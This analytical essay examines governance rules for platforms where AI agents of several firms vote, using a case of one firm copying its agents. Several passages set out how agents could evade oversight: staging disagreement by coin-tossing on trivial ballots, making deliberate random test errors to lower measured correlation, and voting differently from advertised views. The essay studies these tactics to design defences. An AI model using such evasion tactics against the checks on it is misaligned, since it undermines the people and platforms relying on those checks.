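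Hossain and colleagues tested a filter for votes that pool judgements, which ranks decisions by the effective number of voters on the winning side. It helped when they made many judges fail together, but not when the errors were concentrated in a small group. On eight other datasets, they let software choose among several methods, and it picked plain majority voting every time. Kohli found that weighting voters by their correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one task and made the result worse than a simple majority on another. The case that discounting improves answers is therefore weaker than the case for not trusting a count of copies' votes.

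### Staging disagreement

A discount based on past votes encourages a firm to make its agents look different. Gitcoin faced this problem when it considered grouping donors by the exact set of projects they had supported. Miller and colleagues explain that colluding donors could each give a large sum to their favourite project and tiny sums to a unique selection of others, so that the algorithm would put each of them in a different group. Gitcoin dropped the idea. Four trivial projects allow sixteen possible selections, enough for each of the fifth firm's thirteen agents to have a different one.

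A firm's agents can use the same trick with votes by voting together on every important ballot and tossing coins on the trivial ones. If yes and no are equally common, the correlation between two agents' records approaches the share of ballots that are important. With five trivial ballots for each important one, *r* is 1/6, and the thirteen agents count as 13 / (1 + 12/6) = 4.33, enough to outvote the other four firms on every important ballot. The firm gives up nothing of value, and it can supply the trivial ballots itself if members may propose ballots freely.

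The platform could give more weight to important ballots when it calculates *r*, but the firms don't all care about the same things. The fifth firm would also have an incentive to misstate which ballots it cares about. One of its agents could also copy a rival's votes on trivial matters. If the discount covers every pair of voters, this would make the rival look like one of the fifth firm's copies and reduce the rival's weight.

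If copies had to diverge before they could vote, they could stage that too. For instance, a platform might give a descendant its own vote once the correlation between its voting record and its parent's fell below 0.5. The descendant could vote with its parent on every important ballot and toss a coin on an equal number of unimportant ones, which would bring the correlation down to 0.5. A few more coin tosses would take it below. A participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested admitting copies once they had absorbed the values of the wider population. Another replied that a program could learn to pass for a typical member under questioning while pursuing hostile aims. A strict test of divergence would also exclude many human children, who often share their parents' politics.

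Someone else in the discussion proposed replacing the leader with a composite mind built from memories that each citizen contributes, with duplicates merged. Copies would have few new memories, so making them would add little representation. The five firms could do something similar without building a mind. On technical questions, agents could submit evidence instead of votes, and the firms could count each test result or document once, however many agents cited it. The fifth firm would then gain by having its agents discover new things, though someone would have to check that the evidence was genuine.

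### When honest voters agree

Dishonest voters can escape the discount by staging disagreement, but honest ones may not think to do so. A round manager at Gitcoin told Miller and colleagues that donors who had watched projects deliver and independently reached the same conclusion about them lost influence for agreeing. A participant in Buterin's thread worried about the effect on people who support every climate proposal because they care about the climate. Buterin accepted that his scheme discriminates against strong shared preferences, but thought this was often good because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate. His argument is reasonable for subsidies but much less convincing for votes, because members of a minority may have little in common except that the same decisions harm them.

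In the five-firm case, the two weaknesses reinforce each other. Suppose the other four firms have honestly voted together against the fifth firm's plans for years, and their voting records correlate at 0.9. If the platform applies the formula to each side separately, their four votes count as 1.08, while the fifth firm's thirteen agents, having staged disagreements, count as 4.33. The fifth firm then has 80% of the effective votes, compared with 76% under headcount voting.

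Even without staging, the four firms lose voting weight if they rent similar models. If they use different leading models whose errors correlate at 0.56, together they count as 1.49 votes. The fifth firm's thirteen plain copies, whose errors correlate at 0.906, count as 1.10 votes. This gives the fifth firm 42% of the total, more than double its original share.

A voting record doesn't show why voters agree. Two independent agents that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no questions, because both are usually right. Correlating their errors instead of their votes avoids penalising them for this, but it requires questions with known answers, which votes about interests don't have. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen write that natural and planned coordination are mathematically the same, and conclude that a rule should treat both alike. For the five firms, the same point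 is a reason to look for evidence of control outside the votes.

### Who measures likeness

Whoever calculates *r* can greatly affect the result by choosing the questions or the comparison group. Hossain and colleagues found averages from 0.13 to 0.28 for different selections of judges from the same bank of ten. At 0.28 the fifth firm could never outvote four independent rivals, but at 0.13 it could do so with eight agents.

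The choice of measure also matters. Two models might both be wrong on ten questions, give the same wrong answer on six of them, and differ on another twenty that only one gets wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 6/10, or 60%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also counts the questions that only one model got wrong, which gives 6/30, or 20%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a third measure, which adjusts for accuracy and includes the probability each model assigned to each answer. All three are sensible ways to study models, but none is the *r* in the formula, and an organiser who used one as *r* would get a meaningless weight.

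Data on group membership can also be incomplete or unreliable. Gitcoin first looked at public records of the events donors had attended and the organisations they belonged to, but only about a fifth of donors had any. Plurality Network volunteers adjust votes for workplace and political ideology in an experiment they call playful. If these votes decided anything valuable, members would have a reason to misreport both. Yang and colleagues propose a way to estimate the number of distinct lines of reasoning without knowing the right answers, but a firm could instruct its agents to reach the same conclusion through thirteen different lines of reasoning.

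A private test with known answers is probably the best available source. Kohli's estimates settled down after about 200 questions, so the test need not be long. An independent examiner would have to write it, keep it secret and repeat it whenever a firm changed its agents. The examiner should also check accuracy, because agents can lower their correlation by deliberately making random mistakes. For a similar reason, Fortuna and Bertalanič accept a lower correlation as evidence of diversity only if the shared error also falls and the team's answers improve.

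Such a test can't show that agents will vote according to their judgments, so a good score should justify extra weight only on technical questions. The firm that wants the extra weight should have to supply the evidence for it. Until it does, the platform can set *r* at 1 for agents in the same lineage, which makes all thirteen count as one.

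## Majorities that hold despite undetected copies

Conserved votes and similarity discounts both work only if the platform can identify which agents belong together, and some copies will escape any check. If the fifth firm has registered agents through four undetected straw owners, a platform that gives each firm one vote will give the fifth firm five. Computer scientists call each of the four extra voters a Sybil, meaning a voter that counts as independent although another voter's controller directs it.

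Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some undetected copies will always remain. They ask how large a majority a proposal should need so that the copies cannot pass it against the wishes of the genuine voters. They need only a rough estimate of the number of copies to answer this.

### Safety and liveness

Under this approach, the status quo wins unless a proposal gets enough votes. A rule is safe if a proposal passes only when more than half of the genuine voters support it, so copies cannot force a change that genuine voters reject. A rule is live if genuine voters can make a change when enough of them agree, even if every copy opposes it.

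Either property is easy to achieve alone. A platform that never changes anything is safe. One that requires unanimity is also safe, but a single copy can block every proposal.

The definition of safety is one-sided, so a rule still counts as safe if copies block a change that most genuine voters want. Meir, Shahaf and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safe Voting*, a longer treatment by the same group, that they consider adopting a bad proposal worse than keeping a bad status quo.

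### The majority required

Suppose 20 of 100 votes belong to copies, and all 20 support a proposal. If half of the 80 genuine voters also support it, the proposal gets 40 + 20 = 60 votes. The platform should therefore require more than 60. If 59 were enough, the copies and 39 genuine voters could defeat the other 41.

If copies are a fraction *s* of all votes, the same calculation gives

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 1/2 + *s*/2,

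and a proposal must exceed this share to pass.

The copies may instead oppose the proposal, and then the genuine voters have to clear the bar by themselves. They make up 1 − *s* of the votes, so they can do it only if

1 − *s* > 1/2 + *s*/2, which means *s* < 1/3.

If 40 of 100 votes come from copies, a change needs more than 70 votes to pass, so the 60 genuine voters cannot pass one even if they all agree.

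| Copies, as a share of all votes | Votes needed: more than | Support needed among genuine voters if every copy opposes: more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 1/3 | 66.7% | 100%, so impossible |
| 40% | 70% | Impossible |

Shahaf and colleagues consider the requirement quite reasonable if fewer than a tenth of the votes belong to copies. They also note that the limit of one third matches a well-known limit in computing. A network that includes "Byzantine" machines, which may fail in any way or even send false messages, can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its machines are Byzantine.

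Meir and colleagues prove that a more sophisticated rule would not raise the limit. Suppose there are 34 copies, and a proposal gets 66 votes for and 34 against. If the 34 opponents are all copies, every genuine voter wants the change, and a live rule has to allow it. If 34 of the 66 supporters are copies, the genuine voters oppose the change by 34 to 32, and a safe rule has to reject it. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ballots can get both right.

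### The five firms with hidden copies

A proposal needs more votes than the number of copies plus half the number of genuine voters. With five genuine voters, it needs more than 2.5 votes plus one for each copy. In the table, the fifth firm owns all the copies, and its original agent counts as a genuine voter.

| Undetected copies | Votes in all | Votes needed | Fifth firm's votes | Rivals the fifth firm needs to pass a proposal | Can the other four pass one without it? |
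|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 12 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 2 | No |

Each copy gives the fifth firm another vote but also raises the number of votes needed to pass a proposal by one, so the firm always needs two rivals to pass anything. Even with thirteen of seventeen votes, it cannot impose a change alone. Copies do help it block changes, and two are enough to give it a veto, even though they make up less than a third of the votes. The formal limit assumes that all genuine voters can unite against the copies, but the copies' owner is a genuine voter who will vote with them.

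The rule is therefore not replication-proof, so it doesn't contradict Conitzer's theorem. Shahaf and colleagues say the theorem doesn't apply because their rule favours the status quo, whereas Conitzer's rules treat all options alike. That is only part of the explanation, because a rule without lotteries that favours the status quo but never rewards extra votes gives every voter a veto.

Safety is also a weaker requirement than Conitzer's conditions. If 41 of 80 genuine voters support a proposal, 20 copies can raise its total to 61 votes and make it pass. Conitzer's conditions forbid this, but safety permits it because most genuine voters agree with the result. Unlike Conitzer's rules, safety depends on an upper limit on the number of copies, so the platform must have some idea of how many there are, even if it doesn't know which voters are copies.

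### When genuine voters stay away

All of this assumes that everyone votes. Copies rarely abstain, because whoever made them wants to win, but turnout among other voters can be low. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on part of the budget of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

If ten of the 80 genuine voters stay away, and all ten would have opposed the proposal, a proposal that half of the 80 prefer can still get 60 votes. Passing it must therefore still require more than 60 votes, now out of 90 cast. The 70 genuine voters who take part can exceed that number if they agree. If ten more stay away, the remaining 60 can no longer change anything by themselves, even if they all agree.

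In general, the bar is (1 + *s*)/2 of everyone entitled to vote, copies included. If a fraction *m* of that total stays away, genuine voters can exceed the bar only if

1 − *s* − *m* > (1 + *s*)/2, which means 3*s* + 2*m* < 1.

A copy does more harm than an absence because it raises the bar by half a vote as well as taking up a place that a genuine voter might have filled. With no copies, the platform can tolerate the absence of just under half its members, but with 20% copies it must keep absences below 20%. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can do better here either. (They give 20% copies with 20% absent as a workable combination, and 10% with 35%, but both are exactly on the limit, where their own theorem rules out having safety and liveness together.)

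They apply the bar by adding one imaginary vote for the status quo for each copy and each absent voter, then holding an ordinary majority vote. In the example with ten absences, this adds 30 votes, so a proposal with 60 supporters and 30 opponents ties and the status quo stays. This is the same as requiring more than 60 votes, but some members may find it easier to follow.

The limit is less strict if absentees have the same opinions, on average, as those who vote. Copies then need only make up less than a third of the votes cast (3*s* + *m* < 1). With 10% copies and 35% absent, the genuine voters can act again. This guarantee is statistical and becomes reliable only as the number of participants grows, so it would not help a group of five firms. Whoever schedules the ballot can also make absences less random, for instance by calling a vote while a rival's agents are offline.

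Meir and colleagues consider delegation in votes on a number, such as a fee. Each absent voter's ballot goes to the participant whose preferred number is closest, even if that participant is a copy. This restores the limit to one third however low the turnout is, provided that the genuine participants are a random selection and enough of them take part. With *n* genuine participants, the chance that the result shifts further than 5% of the genuine voters could have shifted it by voting differently is at most 0.95^*n*. This bound is 0.6% for a hundred participants and 36% for twenty.

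The proof assumes that absent voters delegate to someone who votes as they would. But a copy might advertise moderate views to attract delegations and then vote differently. If a firm's agent can vote at any hour, giving it standing instructions is safer than delegating.

### More than two options

Adding votes for the status quo works less well in a plurality vote, where the option with the most votes wins. Suppose there are 21 copies among 100 voters, and the genuine voters prefer plan A to plan B by 40 to 39. If the copies back B, it gets 60 votes, and the platform would have to add 60 votes for the status quo to block B. But if the copies voted for the status quo instead, their 21 votes and the 60 added ones would give it 81, more than the 79 genuine voters could give any plan. Once copies exceed a fifth of the votes, no number of added votes makes plurality both safe and live.

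The platform can avoid this by requiring a winning plan to receive more than 1/2 + *s*/2 of the votes and keeping the status quo otherwise. With 21 copies, a plan needs more than 60.5 votes, so B fails. The limit of one third then applies again, as do the limits for absences. But if genuine voters are divided between two improvements, the status quo can win even if nobody voted for it.

If voters rank the options, the platform can compare them in pairs. A plan wins only if it beats every other plan, and the status quo, by the required majority. Shahaf and colleagues adapt a procedure that Ramon Llull described in 1299. The platform first drops every plan that cannot beat the status quo by that majority. Starting with the status quo, it then holds a series of votes in which each winner faces the next plan. Finally, it compares the last winner with any remaining plans that winner has not faced.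 If the winner fails any of these comparisons, the status quo stays.

When members vote on a number, the natural result is the median, the middle value when the votes are put in order. Suppose the platform charges a $10 fee, and 30 genuine voters want to keep it, 15 want $12 and 35 want $14. Their median is $12. If 20 copies vote for $50, the median rises to $14. Shahaf and colleagues would discard as many of the highest votes as there might be copies, here 20, which brings the median back to $12. If the median of the remaining votes is no longer above the current fee, the fee stays the same. When members want a lower fee, the platform discards the lowest votes instead.

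The discarded votes may be genuine, in which case the fee rises by less than the members wanted. The platform can defend this by saying it can't tell whose votes they are. Meir and colleagues found that discarding extreme votes gives the same result as adding votes at the current value. The limit of one third therefore holds for numbers too, as it does when members decide several yes-or-no questions separately.

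### Estimating the number of copies

The platform still has to estimate *s*. Shahaf and colleagues suggest choosing voters at random, investigating whether each is genuine, and using an upper estimate instead of the average. If an audit of 100 randomly chosen members of a large platform finds no copies, the true share could still be about 3%, because an audit of that size would find none about one time in twenty even if 3% of members were copies. The bar should then be 51.5%. If the audit finds ten copies, the upper estimate at the same confidence level is about 16%, and the bar should be 58%.

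Random audits suit this problem because they don't have to cover everyone. Examining contracts, payments and access to an agent's instructions might be too expensive for 10,000 members but affordable for 100. The audits have to be more thorough than the registration checks, which undetected copies have already passed. Shahaf and colleagues mention looking at a voter's Facebook profile, which would reveal little about an AI agent.

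Auditors will still miss some copies. If they recognise only half of the copies they examine, finding ten suggests that the sample contains twenty, and the upper estimate should double too. The platform could measure the share they recognise by secretly registering some copies of its own and checking how many the auditors identify. It should also close the register before the audit and keep it closed until the vote, because the fifth firm could otherwise add a hundred agents after the audit.

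If the platform underestimates the number of copies, the rule is no longer safe. Suppose it assumes that 10 of every 100 voters are copies and requires more than 55 votes, but 20 are copies. A proposal can then pass with 56 votes, 20 from copies and 36 from genuine voters, even though the other 44 genuine voters oppose it. Meir and colleagues measure such an error by how many genuine voters would have had to change sides to make the result legitimate. Here that is five of the 80, or about 6%, which some platforms might tolerate. But if 56 of the voters were copies, the proposal could pass with no genuine support.

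A low threshold for passing a change can do more harm when a ballot contains several questions. In an example from Meir and colleagues, 60 genuine voters and 21 copies vote on three changes by simple majority. A different group of 20 genuine voters supports each change, and the copies support all three. Every change passes by 41 to 40, although two thirds of the genuine voters oppose each one and none wants all three.

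Overestimating the share of copies never makes the rule less safe, but it makes change harder. If the platform assumes that 30 of 100 members are copies when only 10 are, a proposal that the copies oppose needs 66 of the 90 genuine votes instead of 56. Members who like the current rules may therefore want auditors to find copies. One of them could register some easily detected fakes to raise the estimate. Removing the fakes that auditors find would not prevent this, because the auditors would assume there were more among the members they had not examined.

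### Who benefits from the status quo

The main objection to all of these rules is that they favour whoever set the status quo. If the fifth firm wrote the platform's fee schedule before the other firms joined, those firms need more than a simple majority to replace it.

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, defend giving the status quo a special place, quoting Clark Kerr's remark that it is "the only solution that cannot be vetoed". In a vote on one proposal, anyone can choose the status quo by voting no. They think voters should keep that right when there are several proposals, because otherwise whoever writes the ballot can rule out the present arrangement without asking anyone. They repeat an earlier example from Richelson, in which nine voters choose among three plans and the status quo. One plan wins with four first preferences, although five of the nine would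 rather have changed nothing.

This is a good argument for putting the status quo on every ballot, but it doesn't justify giving it extra votes. Only the risk from copies justifies those, so the advantage should be no larger than the evidence about copies requires. If audits find fewer copies, the required majority should be smaller.

The extra votes are also hardest to defend when the copies belong to someone who wants no change. Suppose the fifth firm has 20 copies among 100 voters and uses them to protect its fee schedule. Because the copies vote against repeal, opponents would need 51 of the 80 genuine votes under simple majority voting. The safer rule raises the threshold to protect genuine voters from the copies, but opponents would then need 61 of those votes, which makes the repeal easier for the firm to block.

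How much this matters depends on the decision. Keeping last year's fee for another month does little damage, but keeping software with a known security hole may be worse than adopting a mediocre repair. An expiry date on the fee schedule would force the fifth firm to seek a majority to renew it, but on another question an expiry date would let copies end a rule that most genuine voters wanted to keep.

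The firms can at least choose a fair starting point by agreeing unanimously on the first rules while each has one agent and everyone knows who owns it. They should also decide in advance what happens if an audit finds that a past estimate was too low. In the example where 36 genuine voters and 20 copies defeated 44 genuine voters, the measure that passed becomes the new status quo, and the 44 who opposed it would need 61 votes to repeal it once the platform had corrected its estimate. To avoid protecting a measure that passed only because of copies, the platform could restore the earlier arrangement and hold the vote again.

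## Separate chambers, vetoes and changes to the rules

A higher threshold for change protects genuine voters only while copies are a small minority. If agents vote by headcount, copies may soon make up most of the electorate, and the firms would then need another way to limit the copies' power. They could count people and agents separately and give the two groups different powers. In the five-firm case, each firm would have one vote on the human side. The agent side would include all seventeen agents, thirteen of which belong to the fifth firm.

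The table assumes that each side decides by simple majority and that the fifth firm's agents vote as instructed.

| Arrangement | What the fifth firm can pass | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Agents advise, firms decide | Only what two other firms support | Only what two other firms oppose |
| Agents decide, firms may veto | Anything that three firms don't vote to veto | Everything |
| Agents decide, except on matters reserved to firms | Everything that isn't reserved | Everything that isn't reserved |
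| Both sides must agree | Only what two other firms support | Everything |
| One pool, with a fixed share of votes for agents | Depends on the share | Depends on the share |

### Advice and human vetoes

An advisory body is the safest of these because nobody has to follow its advice, but copying can still distort that advice. If thirteen of seventeen agents recommend the fifth firm's plan, a busy director at another firm may mistake this for broad agreement. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem with reputations, in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for one another, so that it appears to have many independent supporters. They propose linking every agent to a verified principal so that others can disregard endorsements that all come from one source. An advisory body could similarly report how many firms' agents support a plan instead of how many agents do.

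With a human veto, agents make the decisions and the firms can cancel them. Whoever controls the agents then benefits when firms fail to act. If a veto requires three of the five firms, the fifth firm's measure survives whenever two of its four rivals don't vote to cancel it. Agents can also pass measures faster than people can read them. If the agent side passes 100 measures a day and each takes ten minutes to read, a director needs almost seventeen hours a day to read them all.

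A veto for every firm would make bad measures easier to stop, but one obstructive firm could then block everything. It is better to reverse the default, so that a measure lapses unless three firms confirm it. The firms lose some of the speed they wanted from the agents, but the fifth firm can no longer pass a measure just because its rivals were busy.

### Reserved matters

The firms might instead let agents settle routine questions and reserve others for themselves, including who can vote, who can join and how costs are divided. This works only if routine decisions can't achieve the same results as changes to the reserved matters. For example, if the firms reserve voting rules but let agents set technical requirements, the fifth firm's agents could require every agent to run on hardware that only the fifth firm owns. Its rivals would then lose their place on the platform without any change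 to the voting rules.

The firms can reduce this risk by listing what agents may decide and reserving everything else. They also need to settle any dispute about whether a matter is on the list, because otherwise the agents could vote that a reserved matter is routine. Even a short list can be valuable to a replicator. If agents assign tasks, for example, the fifth firm can award itself all the paid work.

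### Two chambers that must agree

If both chambers must approve a measure, the fifth firm still needs two other firms to pass anything, as it did when it had one agent. But its copies give it a veto once it has four agents, because they tie with the rivals' four in the agent chamber and a tied measure fails.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) scores a principal by the size of the smallest group that includes it and can bring about an outcome. The score is 1 if the principal can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. Adding an agent may replicate authority that the principal already has, whereas adding a required reviewer splits that authority and lowers the principal's score.

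If each firm counts as one principal, the fifth firm scores 1 for passing measures under headcount voting. When a chamber of firms is the reviewer, the fifth firm scores 1/3, but so does each of the other firms, because any of them can pass a measure with the fifth firm and one other firm. The scores are equal even though the fifth firm is the only one whose consent is always necessary. *AuthorityLens* cautions that its score doesn't show whether a principal is indispensable, so anyone comparing constitutions should calculate blocking power separately.

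A firm that can block decisions can also demand concessions in return for its consent. If the platform's budget expires every quarter, the fifth firm can refuse to renew it until two rivals accept its fee schedule. The firms could prevent this by letting the old budget continue until they agree on a new one. They could also let four of the five firms override the agent chamber after thirty days, so that the fifth firm could delay a decision the other four supported but not block it.

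Another remedy is to give each lineage one vote in the agent chamber. The fifth firm's copies would then give it no extra votes there, but if agents vote as their firms tell them, the two chambers will always agree, making the second redundant. Such a chamber is useful only if its members can reach different conclusions from their principals, as an independent guardian could.

The human chamber also needs protection against one principal holding several seats. Reid and colleagues treat two controls as foundational: at most one root credential per human principal, and a visible link between each agent and its principal. A chamber of firms would need an equivalent check on ownership. If the fifth firm has seated four straw owners, it controls five of the nine votes in the human chamber as well as a majority of the agents, so requiring both chambers to agree doesn't stop it.

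### A fixed share of votes for agents

The firms could put everyone in one pool but fix the agents' combined share. Suppose agents hold a share *s* of all votes, divided equally among them, and *M* principals divide the rest equally. A principal that controls *k* of *N* agents then has

*s* × *k*/*N* + (1 − *s*)/*M*

of the votes. As it starts more agents, *k*/*N* approaches 1, so its total approaches *s* + (1 − *s*)/*M*. This stays below half, however many agents it starts, only if

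*s* ≤ (*M* − 2) / (2(*M* − 1)).

The limit is 37.5% with five firms, 25% with three and 49.5% with a hundred. With two firms it is zero, because each already has half the votes without any agents.

| Agents' share of all votes | Fifth firm's share with 13 agents | Share it approaches | Agents it needs for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 29% | 33% | Impossible |
| 25% | 34% | 40% | Impossible |
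| 37.5% | 41% | 50% | Impossible |
| 40% | 43% | 52% | 77 |
| 50% | 48% | 60% | 17 |
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 5 |

With a share of 40%, the fifth firm has 43% of the votes when it has thirteen agents and a majority when it has 77. At the earlier assumption of one cent per agent, those 77 agents would cost 77 cents. The firms should therefore consider what fraction of the votes a replicator approaches as it adds agents, rather than the fraction it has today.

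Even the 37.5% limit is too generous for most purposes, because the fifth firm doesn't have to win alone. At that level, with thirteen agents, it has 41% and each rival has about 15%, so it needs one ally where it used to need two. To make sure that it always needs two, the firms must choose *s* so that

*s* + 2(1 − *s*)/5 ≤ 1/2,

which means that *s* can be at most 1/6. The same limit keeps the fifth firm below a third of the votes, so it can't block a measure that needs two thirds by itself. For five firms, a sixth is a more sensible ceiling than three eighths.

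Agents with different principals would also share that sixth very unequally, with the fifth firm's thirteen agents still dominating their class. This is a problem if the purpose is to represent agents in general. Dividing the agents' share by lineage avoids it and returns the fifth firm to 20% at any value of *s*.

### How one ballot can change the franchise

All these limits last only as long as nobody can vote to remove them. Suppose the five firms have conserved votes and the fifth firm proposes headcount voting. It argues that a decision about who may vote concerns every agent that might gain a vote, so all agents should take part in this one ballot. If the other firms accept the argument, the fifth firm's thirteen agents pass the proposal.

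The single exception becomes permanent because repeal under the new rule needs nine of seventeen votes, and the other firms have four. Requiring a three-quarters majority for the change would not have protected them, because thirteen of seventeen votes is 76%.

A group can't vote on its first voting rule without already having one. *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) avoids this regress by having members first agree on a few principles. Every proposal is either accepted or rejected, additional support never turns acceptance into rejection, it doesn't matter which members support a proposal, and two incompatible proposals can't both pass. The paper proves from these principles that the rule must require support from more than half of the members, because otherwise two separate groups could each pass a proposal that contradicts the other's. If members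 also agree to start with the lowest possible requirement, they start with a simple majority.

Members may later want to raise the requirement, for example to protect minorities. Abramowitz and colleagues assume that each member has a preferred requirement and likes others less the further they are from it. In their model, an amendment must pass under both the current rule and the rule it would introduce. They call the second condition posterior consistency and describe it as a safeguard against hypocrisy.

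Suppose one of the five firms wants decisions to require three votes, three want four, and one wants five. Raising the requirement from three to four needs four votes, and four firms support it. Raising it to five needs all five votes, so it fails. Lowering it from four back to three would also need four votes, so three firms that lost a vote couldn't change the rule in order to win.

Without that protection, a group too small to pass a proposal can first lower the number of votes required. In an example from a 2021 poster by Abramowitz and colleagues, proposals need two thirds of the votes, but changes to that rule need only a simple majority. Three fifths of the voters can then lower the requirement to three fifths and pass their proposal. *How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021), the paper that the poster presents, compares this with the "nuclear option" in the United States Senate, where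 a simple majority of senators removed the requirement for a larger majority to end debate on nominations.

Their proofs assume a fixed set of members, and they acknowledge that a real community must decide who its members are and how to add or remove them. The five firms could extend the double test to the franchise, but it would have an awkward result:

| Proposed change | Votes under the current rule | Votes under the new rule | Passes both? |
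|---|---|---|---|
| From conserved votes to headcount | 1 of 5 | 13 of 17 | No |
| From headcount to conserved votes | 4 of 17 | 4 of 5 | No |

The test stops the fifth firm from introducing headcount voting, but if headcount voting is already in place, the test also stops the firm's rivals from abolishing it. Whichever voting rule comes first therefore tends to stay. The firms should adopt conserved votes at the beginning, while each has one agent and none has anything to lose.

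### Comparing the safeguards

Counting votes on amendments under the old rule is the most important safeguard and the easiest to adopt. The old rule has to include both the old majority requirement and the old list of voters. If the firms keep the majority requirement but let new agents vote, they have changed who can vote before voting on the amendment begins.

Counting votes on a rule change under the old rule doesn't stop a coalition from changing voting rights in steps. Suppose three of five firms, each with one vote, use their majority to give themselves three votes each. They then have nine of the eleven votes. Any two of them have six, which is a majority, so they can exclude the third in the same way. They can do this without copying an agent. The other firms would be safer if extra votes for any member required the consent of every firm that didn't receive them.

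A waiting period between the vote and the change gives the losing firms time to find a mistake, persuade a supporter to reconsider or leave the platform with their data, but it doesn't stop a majority that stays together. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) suggests recording everyone's stake before announcing a vote, so that accounts opened afterwards don't count. Like other cut-off dates, this doesn't stop a firm that starts its agents before it proposes headcount voting.

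The platform should also limit how often members can try to change the franchise. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if revolutions and expropriations kept their usual frequency but happened on digital timescales, a person would live through implausibly many of them. Amendments raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a bad amendment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each time it is proposed, annual attempts have about a 1% chance of succeeding within ten years, while daily attempts have a 31% chance of succeeding within one year.

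A closed founding electorate goes further than delay. Only the five original firms could ever change the franchise, so creating more agents would add no votes on such changes. But a sixth firm that joined the next month would never have a say, even after ten years of paying its fees. And if the fifth firm bought two of the other founders, it would control three of the five founding votes unless the platform merged votes under common ownership. The firms could instead let newcomers into this electorate after a set period, provided that the existing electorate admits them as independent principals.

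*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for buildings whose systems AI agents run, includes entrenchment in its definition of a constitution, meaning that amending the constitution takes a more demanding procedure than changing ordinary rules such as tariffs. The constitution also binds every agent, regardless of who built it, and controls how agents change the ordinary rules. Machinery separate from the agents enforces the constitution. In a building, that machinery would be a digital model of the building, and errors in the model would carry over to enforcement, according to the paper.

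Requiring a supermajority of agents protects a rule only weakly, because the fifth firm can start as many agents as it needs. Requiring the agreement of four out of five firms protects it much more strongly. The firms also have to entrench the amendment procedure, or a smaller majority could change that first and then the rule.

*How to Amend a Constitution?* warns against too much entrenchment, because people who can't change a rule may stop regarding it as legitimate and overthrow it. In a mild example from the early United States, the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to an amendment, but the Constitution that replaced them took effect once nine of the thirteen states had approved it. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) cites this as a case in which unanimity soon gave way to a qualified majority. If one of the five firms blocked every amendment,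 the other four might likewise be tempted to start a new platform.

For five firms, the best combination is probably to give each firm one vote on changes to voting rights, require four votes in favor, and hold a second vote after a delay. The fifth firm's agents would not affect either vote. If that firm persuaded three rivals both times, the change would at least have the support of four real members.

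### AgentCity

Few designs for societies of agents combine these safeguards. The most detailed is AgentCity (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), an economy of agents with different owners. Its government has three branches: agents make rules about tasks, software carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written.

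AgentCity reserves some matters for humans. Only they can change its foundational contracts, which set out its purpose, its limits and the separation of its branches. In the current design, humans also write the procedural rules. They set quorums and the minimum deposits that agents pay, and agents set budgets, deadlines and quality standards for tasks. A human panel of at least five can freeze operations and amend the constitution. Panel members can't judge a case if their address is linked to a participating agent.

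Within the agents' branch, each agent has one vote, regardless of its reputation or deposit. A proposal needs five sponsors, and a vote needs 60% of agents to take part. Agents rank the options, and software compares them in pairs. In the five-firm case, the fifth firm's thirteen agents could sponsor a proposal, meet the quorum and win every comparison by themselves. The other firms' four agents couldn't sponsor a rival proposal. The fifth firm could therefore control the rules for tasks, but it couldn't use that control to change voting rights.

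AgentCity permanently records each new agent's principal, which the agent inherits from its creator. The platform therefore has most of the information needed for a conserved vote, but doesn't use it when counting votes. A fairness rule for sharing out work has a similar gap, because it measures how evenly tasks are spread among agents. If all seventeen agents did the same amount of work, the result would be perfect equality even though one firm would have 76% of the work.

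AgentCity compares agents' rankings to detect blocs, and it delays a proposal if a suspected bloc could decide it. Ruan and Zhang planned a preregistered experiment to test this, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, fifteen hostile agents would join, five of them instructed to submit identical rankings. The target was to detect at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of voting.

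Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that identical rankings are the easiest to detect, and that agents which coordinate only on important votes may escape detection indefinitely. Five agents among about 200 are also far from a majority. The experiment excludes human owners who deliberately misuse their agents, so it does not cover the fifth firm. Software with fixed rules replaces the human judges, so the plan can show whether the procedure works as written but not whether busy people would use their powers in time.

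### Noopolis and simulated polities

Noopolis is a much smaller experiment, in which 99 language-model agents drafted a constitution and one of them turned it into code. Agents become citizens once they have made three posts and existed for seven days. A two-thirds vote can amend the constitution or exile a citizen, and a vote is valid if at least a fifth of active citizens take part.

The citizenship test, meant to keep out fake accounts, is easy for an agent to pass. The fifth firm's twelve spawned agents would need 36 posts and a week to pass it. The firm would then have more than two thirds of the votes, enough to change the constitution and exile its rivals' agents. Nobody has tested this in Noopolis, where one developer runs the whole system. In a progress report, the developer listed 104 citizens among 112 agents and no exile proceedings. The developer also reviewed the agents' code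 before adopting it, so a human made the final decision regardless of the constitution.

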